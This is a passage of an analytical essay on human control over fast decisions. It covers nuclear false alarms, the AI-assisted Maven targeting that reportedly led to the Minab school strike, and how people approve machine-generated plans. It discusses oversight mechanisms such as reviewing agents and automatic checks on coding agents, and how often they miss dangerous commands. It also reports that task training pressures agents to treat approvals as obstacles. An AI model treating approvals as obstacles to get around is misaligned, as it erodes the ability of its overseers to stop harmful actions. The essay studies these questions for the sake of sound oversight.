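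Perimeter almost certainly existed, since former Soviet officers described it after the Cold War, and in 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service. It is much less certain which sensors had to agree, whether the operator could realistically refuse, and how much of the present version works without people. Some of the former officers defended it as a way to prevent haste, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning.

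### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air-defence headquarters, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded an exercise scenario into the live warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the same picture appeared at three other command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews ran to their aircraft. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and the officials in charge decided against retaliation.

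On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning of attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later said that Odom called him in the night to report 2,200 missiles. By his account, Odom called again one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, and said that other warning systems showed nothing. Kimball (2019) dates the call to this alarm, but *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (Unredacted, 2012) attributes the false report to exercise tapes, which caused the 1979 alarm. According to *On June 3, 1980, warning*, a post on the Democratic Underground forum, Odom's notes raise doubts about whether the call took place, and Brzezinski may have combined two alarms. The story is therefore weak evidence of how close Carter came to a decision.

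Real missiles could also set off the system. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that the Soviet Union had launched missiles from the Kurile Islands in March 1980, as it often did. The area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers called a conference to assess the threat.

The best-known Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when satellites signalled one American launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He later said he reported a malfunction because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and because he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars then detected no missiles. Investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting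 off high clouds. Much of the story depends on Petrov's memory, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

In each case people had time to compare the alarm with something else, either another sensor or their own idea of how a war would begin. The comparison matters because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system gives one convincing false alarm every ten years, while a real surprise attack comes once every thousand years. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If a second, independent sensor is right 99 times in 100 and also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises only to about a half. In a crisis that makes an attack a hundred times more likely, the same two readings would raise that chance to about 99 per cent.

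Warning officers take the international situation into account, according to Chambers and colleagues. This protects against mistakes in calm years, but it also makes officers more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

### How much choice the president has

Blair thought the president's choice was largely nominal. Long before any warning, planners had marked missile bases, air bases and command centres as "time urgent" targets, and the National Security Archive (2019) traces the risk of a mistaken launch to those plans. Under the procedures, the president then has a few minutes to pick from a short list of options. Michael Hayden, a retired general and former head of the CIA, similarly said in 2016 that the system is "not designed to debate the decision" (quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*,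 2016).

Blair also worried that presidents have too much power, because no Cabinet member can stop one from ordering a nuclear strike. The two complaints are compatible because a president who wants to strike first can choose the day and study the options for weeks, while one responding to a warning has only minutes to use the same formal authority.

Chambers and colleagues give the fullest public defence of the system. Congress requested their study, which they wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. It draws on 33 interviews with current and former officials and other experts. They argue that a launch is never the presumed outcome, because the president can always wait, ask for more information or choose another response. Several administrations have also had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. If Russia destroyed the silos,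 submarines at sea could still retaliate.

The submarines are the strongest part of this defence, because they could still retaliate if the president refused to launch and the silo missiles were lost. Under the threshold rule for acting on a warning, a president who thinks a mistaken launch is 99 times as harmful as losing the silo missiles should launch only if more than 99 per cent sure the attack is real. In the example above, the probability is only about 50 per cent when two sensors agree in a calm year, so the president should wait.

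By the counterfactual test, the president decides whether to launch but has much less control over what the launch would consist of. Chambers and colleagues themselves expect presidents to rely most on prepared options when time is shortest. Training could help, and officers have already made the conference scripts more conversational and less like an interrogation. But most of the people likely to advise a president have had minimal exposure to the process. The study relied heavily on people who had helped run the system, but they had little reason to exaggerate the advisers' inexperience.

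The study also argues that ready missiles deter attacks, because Russia can't count on destroying them before they launch and knows that a president with minutes to think might order a huge response. The second reason treats haste as part of the threat, which works better the less predictable the president's response is. That is hard to reconcile with the assurance that a president would use those minutes calmly.

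Both sides cite the false alarms. Defenders are reassured that officers identified every past false alarm before it led to a presidential decision. But Kimball counts only four serious American ones in 1979 and 1980. Even if each had had a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster, all four would have ended safely about 41 per cent of the time, so the safe outcomes don't prove that the risk was small.

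### Buying more time

Chambers and colleagues assess several ways to relieve the pressure:

| Proposal | How it would help | Main limit or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Better satellites and radars | Earlier and more reliable warning | Flight time sets the limit, so even perfect detection adds only seconds or minutes |
| Watching for signs that an enemy is preparing to attack | Advisers start work before the launch | Analysts may read too much into what they see |
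| A crisis handbook, and rehearsals for senior advisers | Less time lost on learning the procedure | Busy leaders attend rarely, and news of a poor performance could leak |
| Mobile ICBMs | The president loses less by waiting | Cost, and political opposition at home |
| Non-nuclear missiles for some urgent targets | An alternative to a nuclear strike | Adversaries may expand their nuclear forces in response |
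| De-alerting, which makes missiles physically unable to launch for hours or days | Rules out a launch within minutes | Both sides may race to restore readiness in a crisis |

The paper recommends preparation and sturdier communications, and opposes de-alerting. Its main objection is that in a crisis Russia would have a reason to strike before the United States could make its missiles ready again. Crews might also lose skill. Reviews in 2009 and 2010 also advised against de-alerting. A secret promise not to launch quickly would keep more of the deterrent effect than de-alerting would, but only until Russia found out.

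These drawbacks are real, but the study's own evidence weakens the objection to de-alerting. If American submarines are as safe as the study describes, a Russian attack on de-alerted silos would still bring retaliation. The study's case for ICBMs rests partly on the fact that an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of silos, which would remain true if the missiles inside took a day to prepare. The United States also keeps its nuclear bombers off alert in peacetime, so it already accepts some risk of a race to put weapons back on alert. The objection would be much stronger if submarines became easier to find. Russia, which relies more on land-based missiles, has shown little interest in joint de-alerting.

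### Human control after 2024

American policy still gives the president sole authority to order a nuclear launch. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call China's agreement a valuable first step. They report that AI in nuclear operations is a low priority for the Pentagon, which has used AI mainly for intelligence, planning and office work.

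The 2024 statement covers only the last choice in Blair's timeline. A program could judge the threat at minute 4 and rank the options at minute 9, and both governments would still have complied with it as long as a person chose at minute 17. Early-warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that further agreements must turn the broad principle into working safeguards.

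Russia did not join the statement, and it may see an advantage in automation. Schwartz and Horowitz gave British MPs and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike on NATO countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more convincing when an automated system would carry it out. A government that wants its reckless threats believed therefore has a reason to give up the human choice that Biden and Xi promised to keep.

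## Target lists and plans produced with AI

A president in a nuclear crisis picks from options that planners spent years compiling. Commanders in an ordinary air campaign also work from target lists that others have prepared, and software now does much of that work. The United States used such lists when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and one of the places it struck that day was a primary school.

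### From a database entry to a strike

The **kill chain** is the military term for the sequence that leads from information to an attack. A fixed target, such as a barracks, often enters it years before any war, when an analyst records a location and what stands there. The main American database of these records is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule.

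The **Maven Smart System**, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon, uses such records. The right-hand column below draws mainly on a description in Military Times, an American newspaper for the armed forces.

| Step | What people do | What Maven adds |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Analysts enter a site and its use in a database | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen |
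| Selection | Targeting staff choose sites that serve the campaign's aims | Ranks the candidates by importance |
| Vetting | Analysts check that the intelligence is accurate | Disputed after the school strike |
| Review | Lawyers and civilian-harm specialists look for reasons not to strike | Drafts a legal justification |
| Approval | A commander decides whether and when to strike | Recommends a weapon |
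| Strike | A crew fires at the coordinates | Helps put together the strike package |

Palantir built Claude, Anthropic's language model, into Maven, where it produces the ranking and the legal drafts. The Decoder explains that vetting is optional under American doctrine. Human Rights Watch (2026) credits U.S. forces with strengthening the middle steps in recent years by using several intelligence sources, adding teams that advise on nearby civilians, and confirming that a target is lawful before anyone approves the strike.

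Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut hours of work to minutes, according to *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, Indian broadcaster NDTV's account of Bloomberg's investigation. A targeting team can use the saved time to check its targets or to prepare more of them. Suppose a target used to take three hours to prepare and now takes ten minutes. In 60 working hours, the team could once prepare 20 targets. Now it can prepare the same 20 and spend nearly three hours checking each, or prepare 360 and check none.

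### The first day of the war

U.S. forces under Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Officials told Bloomberg that the aim was to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond.

Commanders approved many of these targets before the first missile launch, but accounts differ on how long they had. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the collapse of negotiations with Iran left only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Democratic senators object that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Both accounts can be true if the planners had weeks to prepare the campaign but only days to settle the target list.

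It is also unclear how much of the list came from software. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Military Times reports that Maven produced hundreds of strike coordinates. A July letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets", which suggests many sites were on file long before. For those sites, the software would have influenced when they came up for attack more than whether anyone considered them targets.

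Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of information quickly, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. No published report contradicts him or describes a machine launching a strike by itself. But he was describing formal authority, which a commander can fully hold while knowing almost nothing about the building at the target coordinates.

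### The school at Minab

Minab is a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 that morning. The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

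Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school while classes were in session, according to Bloomberg findings recounted by Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. A preschool teacher told Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, that she led her five- and six-year-olds out to the road and told them not to look back.

Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 182. *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (Pfeiffer, 2026) gives Drop Site's count as at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and the pharmacy beside it. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

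The building had looked like a school for years:

| Date | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school site and the base as one compound | CNN |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance | CNN |
| 2018 | Images show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Bloomberg |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the main targeting database | Los Angeles Times, Bloomberg |
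| After 2019 | Staff review the site several more times without updating the database | Los Angeles Times |
| December 2025 | Images show people apparently playing in the school yard | CNN |

The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. Such imagery would date from about 2019, when pictures anyone could buy already showed the pitch and the walls. Either the officials had a poor image or nobody recognised what was in it.

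In March, CNN's Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that CENTCOM had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the databases. In July, Cohen cited three sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* who said that the databases carried warnings that records on Iranian targets were badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the three said the commanders had done so for "expediency".

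The same July report explains why the school's record was among those neglected. Pentagon leaders kept pressing more junior officers to supply targets quickly, as Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, relayed it. Analysts did not have time to update every record, so they began with mobile and high-threat sites such as missile launchers. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that lower-priority fixed sites went largely unverified. The order was sensible, but if CNN's sources are right, the mistake was to strike lower-priority sites before anyone had checked them.

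The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff might also have asked what the building was. Officials told Bloomberg that Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut that staff by about 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's team from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that officials later refilled a handful of those posts for the Iran campaign. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike, and the rules did not require one to.

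### An inquiry nobody outside has read

Almost all of this comes from anonymous officials. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school, and the Pentagon's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible became public through leaks. Members of Congress said that an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report on the strike in April. CENTCOM had still not released it in July. An American official told CNN that the report was delayed because it had to trace failures that went back years.

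In mid-October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* found that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest, but had not settled on a date. Both houses of Congress were considering bills that would force its release.

The secrecy also harms military operations. CNN's sources said CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used it. The DIA normally does a full review of the intelligence after a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had ordered one. A U.S. official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review.

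The leaks deserve some caution because intelligence officers, commanders and Palantir all have reasons to blame somebody else, and the first accounts were confused. In March, one person told The Washington Post (2026) that there was an arms depot in the same area, but did not know whether the missiles had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. The later reports agree on the old record and the unconnected note, but much less on what part the software played.

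### Old records or misplaced trust

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former military officials blame the thousands of people who study satellite photographs and build target lists ahead of possible wars. The officials think AI would have been unlikely to overlook the small changes in pictures and the public information that these people missed. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the military almost certainly attacked the coordinates it had been given, and that AI was not the main problem.

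Bloomberg's sources inside the Pentagon inquiry accept that the record was old but emphasize the software's role more. They said some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

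If both Palantir and the officials are telling the truth, the check for stale records was missed because the staff thought Maven was doing it and the company thought the staff were. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior similarly gains less from checking a subordinate's work when she trusts it. Here, the staff trusted Maven to make a check that, by Palantir's account, was never part of its job. According to Bloomberg, Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence and looks for reasons to disqualify a target, which suggests that it didn't do so reliably before.

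The Pentagon's program received the school with its old label and, according to officials, recommended it as a target for the first day. Semafor's sources may be right that a different program, built to compare new images with old entries, would have caught the error. Some targeting experts want one that checks targets against public services such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person.

The published accuracy figures don't settle the matter either. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, while human analysts were right 84 per cent of the time. Those figures are old, and they measure how well software recognises objects in images, whereas the label at Minab came from a database. A better comparison may be an experimental Air Force program from 2021, which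 was right about 25 per cent of the time although its own confidence rating was 90 per cent. An Air Force general said it had been trained on the wrong data. A program like that would pass almost any confidence threshold of the kind White proposes, despite being wrong three times in four.

### Why several reviewers missed it

With Maven in use, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders still took part in approving targets. Officials say that confidence in the site's military status stayed high from one stage to the next.

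Several reviewers provide much less protection than they appear to when they all rely on the same source. Suppose five people each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing that a target is wrong. If each looks at separate evidence, an error gets past all five about 3 per cent of the time. If all five read the same database entry, the other four add almost nothing to the first, and the error gets through about half the time. A lawyer who reads that a building is an IRGC facility can check that such facilities are lawful targets, but cannot tell from the entry that children are inside.

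Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times that they leave the final decision to an operator, who gives the command to strike. An operator watching live video can see evidence that was not in the target list. A crew launching a Tomahawk at distant coordinates usually has only those coordinates, so giving the crew the final decision makes them responsible for the strike but provides no new information about the target.

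### At which step was the decision made?

The answer depends on which decision one means, because nobody appears to have decided to attack a school.

The judgement that the building was military came from whoever first classified the compound and everyone who later reviewed the site and left the entry unchanged. They had no particular strike in mind, but they settled the most important fact about the target, much as the railway staff of 1914 settled the direction of a war they had not chosen.

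A commander approving the Minab site as one of hundreds of targets could have refused it with little loss, but without a reason to single it out, the commander had no way of knowing that it should be refused. Better judgement would not have helped much without a recent photograph of the site.

The senior commanders who reportedly set the warnings aside were in a much stronger position, because they could have spared the school without knowing anything about Minab. They only had to decide whether to strike fixed sites that nobody had rechecked, and they could have held those sites back for a few days because naval bases don't move. Leaving some bases untouched would have given Iran more to fight with, but U.S. forces had more than 1,000 other places to hit in the meantime. By the counterfactual test, this was the last point at which a different judgement would have saved the school with military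 consequences the decision-makers could accept. This conclusion relies on CNN's account of the warnings, which CENTCOM has neither confirmed nor denied.

It is not known whether those commanders also skipped formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the programme behind the system, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Commanders who are short of targeting staff will be tempted to use software instead.

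Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste can lead to errors. She distinguished targets that appear during a fight from those on a prepared list, especially when a government starts the operation by choice. A crew has minutes to act against an enemy launcher that is about to fire. The school was on a prepared list and did not require such a fast decision. The time to check it was short because political leaders in Washington chose when to begin the operation.

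### Trials of machine-made plans

Minab is a single, disputed case. Experiments can compare people with and without AI under the same conditions, but they leave out much of what made the first day in Iran difficult.

The U.S. Air Force ran a series of trials in 2025 called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Officers who direct air battles worked through simulated problems, some with software and some without. The Air Force reported that in the second trial the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working alone, with a similar rate of errors. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

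The program offers some 300 options per problem, more than any officer can compare in the time a battle allows. Something has to shorten the list, and whatever shortens it has most of the influence over the choice. Even at a similar error rate, the program also produces many more bad options than people do. If both are wrong one time in 20, a team that offers ten options per problem averages one bad option every two problems, while a program that offers 300 averages about 15 per problem.

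In the third trial, the Air Force found that software worked up to 90 per cent faster than people. The best program's courses of action were viable 97 per cent of the time. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action were viable. These figures compare the best program with people in general, and they come from the Air Force, which wants the technology. They are still good evidence that software can produce workable plans quickly when its inputs are right. The organisers of a simulation know what is on the map, so a trial of this kind would not test how well the software plans with a map that is ten years old.

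Language models have drafted ground plans as well. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a model a mission, a description of the terrain and the positions of both forces, and had it write courses of action that a commander could amend in ordinary language. They tested the plans in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. The model produced sound plans within seconds and revised them on request, and models have improved greatly since then. But a game tests whether a plan beats the game's opponent, so the results are little evidence of whether a tired colonel would notice a bad assumption in the plan.

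Horowitz and Kahn (2024) came closer to that question in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study of **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or other evidence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

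The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study can't show how often a trained commander would give way. Officers have more expertise, but they also have superiors waiting for an answer. The pattern is still worrying, because an army that introduces a new system in a hurry, with a short course for everyone, will produce many people who know a little about it.

### The case for speed, and the hearing in September

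One can accept all of this and still argue for faster targeting. Sensors now collect more data than analysts can read, and a missile launcher that moves every few hours will be gone before a slow headquarters has finished assessing it. Striking many sites at once can also shorten a war by leaving the enemy fewer weapons to shoot back with. Matviyuk, who keeps a human in charge of the final strike, thinks automatic targeting works well in massive offensives against uncamouflaged targets, which may include many of Iran's fixed bases.

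The Pentagon acted on this view in March 2026, weeks after the strike, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memorandum that made Maven an official programme and pushed all the services to adopt it by September.

The case for speed is much stronger for the launcher than for the base. Speed helps when the target will move or fire, and the analysts updated the records of such targets first. When a building has stood in the same place for a decade, an extra day of checking does less harm and the record is more likely to be out of date, yet the list scheduled both kinds of target for the first day.

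Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab supports that point, since people gave approval throughout and it did not help. It is weaker evidence that the software's speed was to blame. A slower process that also skipped the check could have killed the same children by relying on the old entry, though it would have reached fewer sites on the first day and left more time to look at them.

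Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former CENTCOM director of intelligence, has said that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. By mid-October the Pentagon had not said publicly which commander would be held responsible for Minab.

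## What it takes to approve plans at machine speed

A government can hold a commander responsible for a strike without having given that commander any means of judging it. For an approval to count as a decision, four conditions have to hold:

1. **The approver understands the plan.** They know what it would do and which facts it depends on.
2. **There is a real alternative.** The approver could choose something else, even if only to wait.
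3. **There is time to examine the plan**, and not only to read its title.
4. **The approver can refuse at a cost they can bear.**

The second and fourth conditions restate the counterfactual test. The other two ensure that the approver has a judgement to test. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser had no alternative. The captain of the *Vincennes* could have held fire, but had no time to check what he was told. Whoever approved the school at Minab as a target could have refused with almost no downside, but did not know what the building was.

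### How much the approver has to understand

According to The Cipher Brief, people lose most of the speed that the machine offers if they redo its work, but if they don't, it is unclear why they are involved.

Checking a plan can take much less work than making one, so the dilemma is less severe than it looks. A program may compare thousands of ways to send 40 lorries down three roads. An officer who knows that a bridge on one road collapsed this morning can reject the result in seconds if it uses that road. The officer needs to see the few facts the calculation depends on and how old they are, but doesn't need to follow the whole calculation.

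People can also consider questions that the machine's calculation didn't cover. According to an article in War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether it should. In the article's example, a lawful strike would kill an enemy commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire. A reviewer who knows about the talks can help decide whether to strike without recalculating the blast.

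Strikes on the first day in Iran came an average of 86 seconds apart, and the same article treats this as the time for each decision. That is right only if one person approves every strike, one after another, around the clock. Ten commanders sharing the work would have more than 14 minutes for each target. An army can therefore allow more time for each decision by adding approvers, if it has enough people who know the subject.

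### One plan, a class of plans, or limits

A person can approve a single action, every action of a certain type, or anything a machine does within set limits. OpenAI offers all three in Codex, its program that writes and runs code. The user can approve an action once or approve all actions of that type for the rest of the session. Codex also works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do most things without asking.

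| What the person approves | In Codex | At the bridge | What the person has to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | This command, once | This demolition, now | What this action will do |
| A class of plans | This type of command, until the session ends | Any demolition on the prepared list | The worst plan that fits the description |
| Limits | Anything inside the sandbox | Anything the engineers do on the near bank before dawn | The worst thing possible within the limits |

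Class approval is the easiest to get wrong, because a short description can cover more than the approver has in mind. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python". Python is a programming language, so such a command can do almost anything. A commander who approves strikes on "all naval facilities in the database" makes a similar mistake if the database still lists a building that the navy left years ago.

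Approving limits is a form of pre-delegated authority, and the limits need the same parts as any other delegation, including a way to withdraw permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much an agent does on its own, whatever its abilities. An army could likewise set narrow limits on a very capable planning program. The person who sets the limits decides what the machine may do, but it would be misleading to say that this person, or an operator watching the screen, decided each action.

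### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes a way to organise AI systems so that people keep control of large tasks. He argues against handing a task to one system that makes its own plans and carries them out. In his **open agency model**, different systems have different roles:

1. People state a goal, with a budget and a deadline.
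2. Several AI models propose different plans.
3. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people choose with their help.
4. Separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps.
5. Further systems monitor the results, so that people can revise the plan.

This arrangement helps with three of the four conditions. Competing proposals give people alternatives, criticism helps them understand what they are choosing, and small steps make it easier to stop. Drexler adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection", so the system that proposes a plan is responsible for explaining it well.

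The model does not give people more time to approve plans. Drexler thinks it fits work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which combines many skills over months. For driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions follow quickly on one another, he thinks a single agent may be efficient and cause no problems. Planning a campaign is more like building a factory, and intercepting a missile is more like driving. Much AI-assisted targeting is also more like building a factory, but commanders may make targeting decisions as quickly as a driver makes decisions on the road.

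If the proposing and criticising systems finish in seconds and the approver needs ten minutes, the obvious way to save time is to have the criticising systems select one plan and show the approver only that. The approver then again has one finished plan and a deadline. War on the Rocks calls a version of this the "triage trap", in which the system determines which options a commander sees.

Organisations in a hurry are also tempted to save effort by using one model for every role. Drexler defines the roles and not the systems that fill them, so his scheme allows this, but he also wants the critics to be independent. A critic trained on the same data as the proposer may have the same blind spots, and its agreement then adds little, just as a second reviewer adds little by reading the same database entry as the first.

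OpenAI has built a small version of the separation. When Codex wants to do something outside its sandbox, a second agent can review the request. Trębacz and colleagues give a practical reason for using a second agent, which is that training the first one to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. In their illustration, based on OpenAI's own use, Codex takes 10,000 actions:

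- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval.
- 720 go to the reviewing agent, which approves 713.
- Of the seven it refuses, Codex finds a safer way to continue in four cases, and asks the user in three.

The reviewing agent cut the number of times Codex would interrupt the user from 720 to three. The user still decides those three cases and the limits, but whoever designed the reviewer has most of the authority over the other 717 requests.

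### An invented example: 200 plans an hour

In a hypothetical example, a program sends a headquarters 200 plans an hour, two of them bad, and one officer reviews them. If the officer spends three minutes on each plan, they can review only 20 in an hour, and they notice four out of five bad plans among those. If they spend 18 seconds on each, they can review all 200 but notice only one bad plan in five.

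| How the officer spends the hour | Bad plans among those examined | Chance of noticing each | Bad plans caught per hour, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes each on 20 random plans | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 18 seconds each on all 200 plans | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Three minutes each on 20 plans picked by a filter | 1.6 | 80% | 1.28 |

The officer who carefully reviews a random sample makes 20 real decisions but catches the fewest bad plans. Skimming catches more if the officer notices at least 8 per cent of the bad ones, though hardly any of the 200 approvals meets the conditions for a decision. An organisation that wants fewer errors may therefore instruct the officer differently from one that wants real decisions.

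The last row assumes a filter that places 80 per cent of the bad plans among the 20 that the officer examines. The officer then catches eight times as many as with a random sample. Nine more officers carefully reading everything else would raise the number of bad plans caught only from 1.28 to 1.6.

The filter's author now has much of the authority. The officer can reject any of the 20 plans but never sees the other 180, which go ahead because they didn't match the author's idea of a bad plan. If the author didn't think of outdated maps, plans based on outdated maps go through. The author has the same kind of control as Aghion and Tirole's well-informed subordinate, perhaps without knowing the headquarters or the war.

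Random checks are a slow way to find out how good the filter is, because only one in 450 of the unexamined plans is bad. An officer who does 20 reviews an hour and uses three of them on these plans will catch a bad one about once in 190 hours. It is faster to slip known bad plans into the stream and count how many the filter passes to the officer, though someone has to make sure nobody carries them out.

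### What programmers do when there is too much to review

Software companies have already faced this problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are added.

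| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Early 2025 level | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | Early 2025 level | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

If the shares and totals cover the same periods, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but roughly nine times as many went through without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have given some of those approvals after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

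He and his colleagues found no visible fall in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. This is evidence that less human review can be tolerable when automated review takes over. But the researchers warn that these measures miss many defects and that a single company with an unlimited AI budget is not typical. A company can also undo a bad change the next day, which an army can't do with a strike.

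They advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of the code that nobody reads. The company would then choose which class of changes to approve, instead of letting that class grow as reviewers fall behind.

Figures on individual approvals come from firms that sell the software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. A research vendor ran a better test by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replacing one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after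 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with files they cared about. But this doesn't easily explain the drop within a session, since their own files weren't at risk at the start either.

Those rates can replace the invented 20 per cent in the example. At 18 seconds a plan, the officer finishes the first 50 in a quarter of an hour. If the officer notices 17 per cent of the bad plans in those 50 and 5 per cent after that, skimming catches about 0.16 bad plans an hour, no better than reading 20 plans at random. Military plans differ from computer commands, so this only illustrates how much fatigue could matter.

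The automatic check refused 89 per cent of the same commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that making people click "OK" repeatedly will not keep a system safe, but points out that the check would have let through the other 11 per cent. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Adding a hurried reviewer after the check would have raised the total caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

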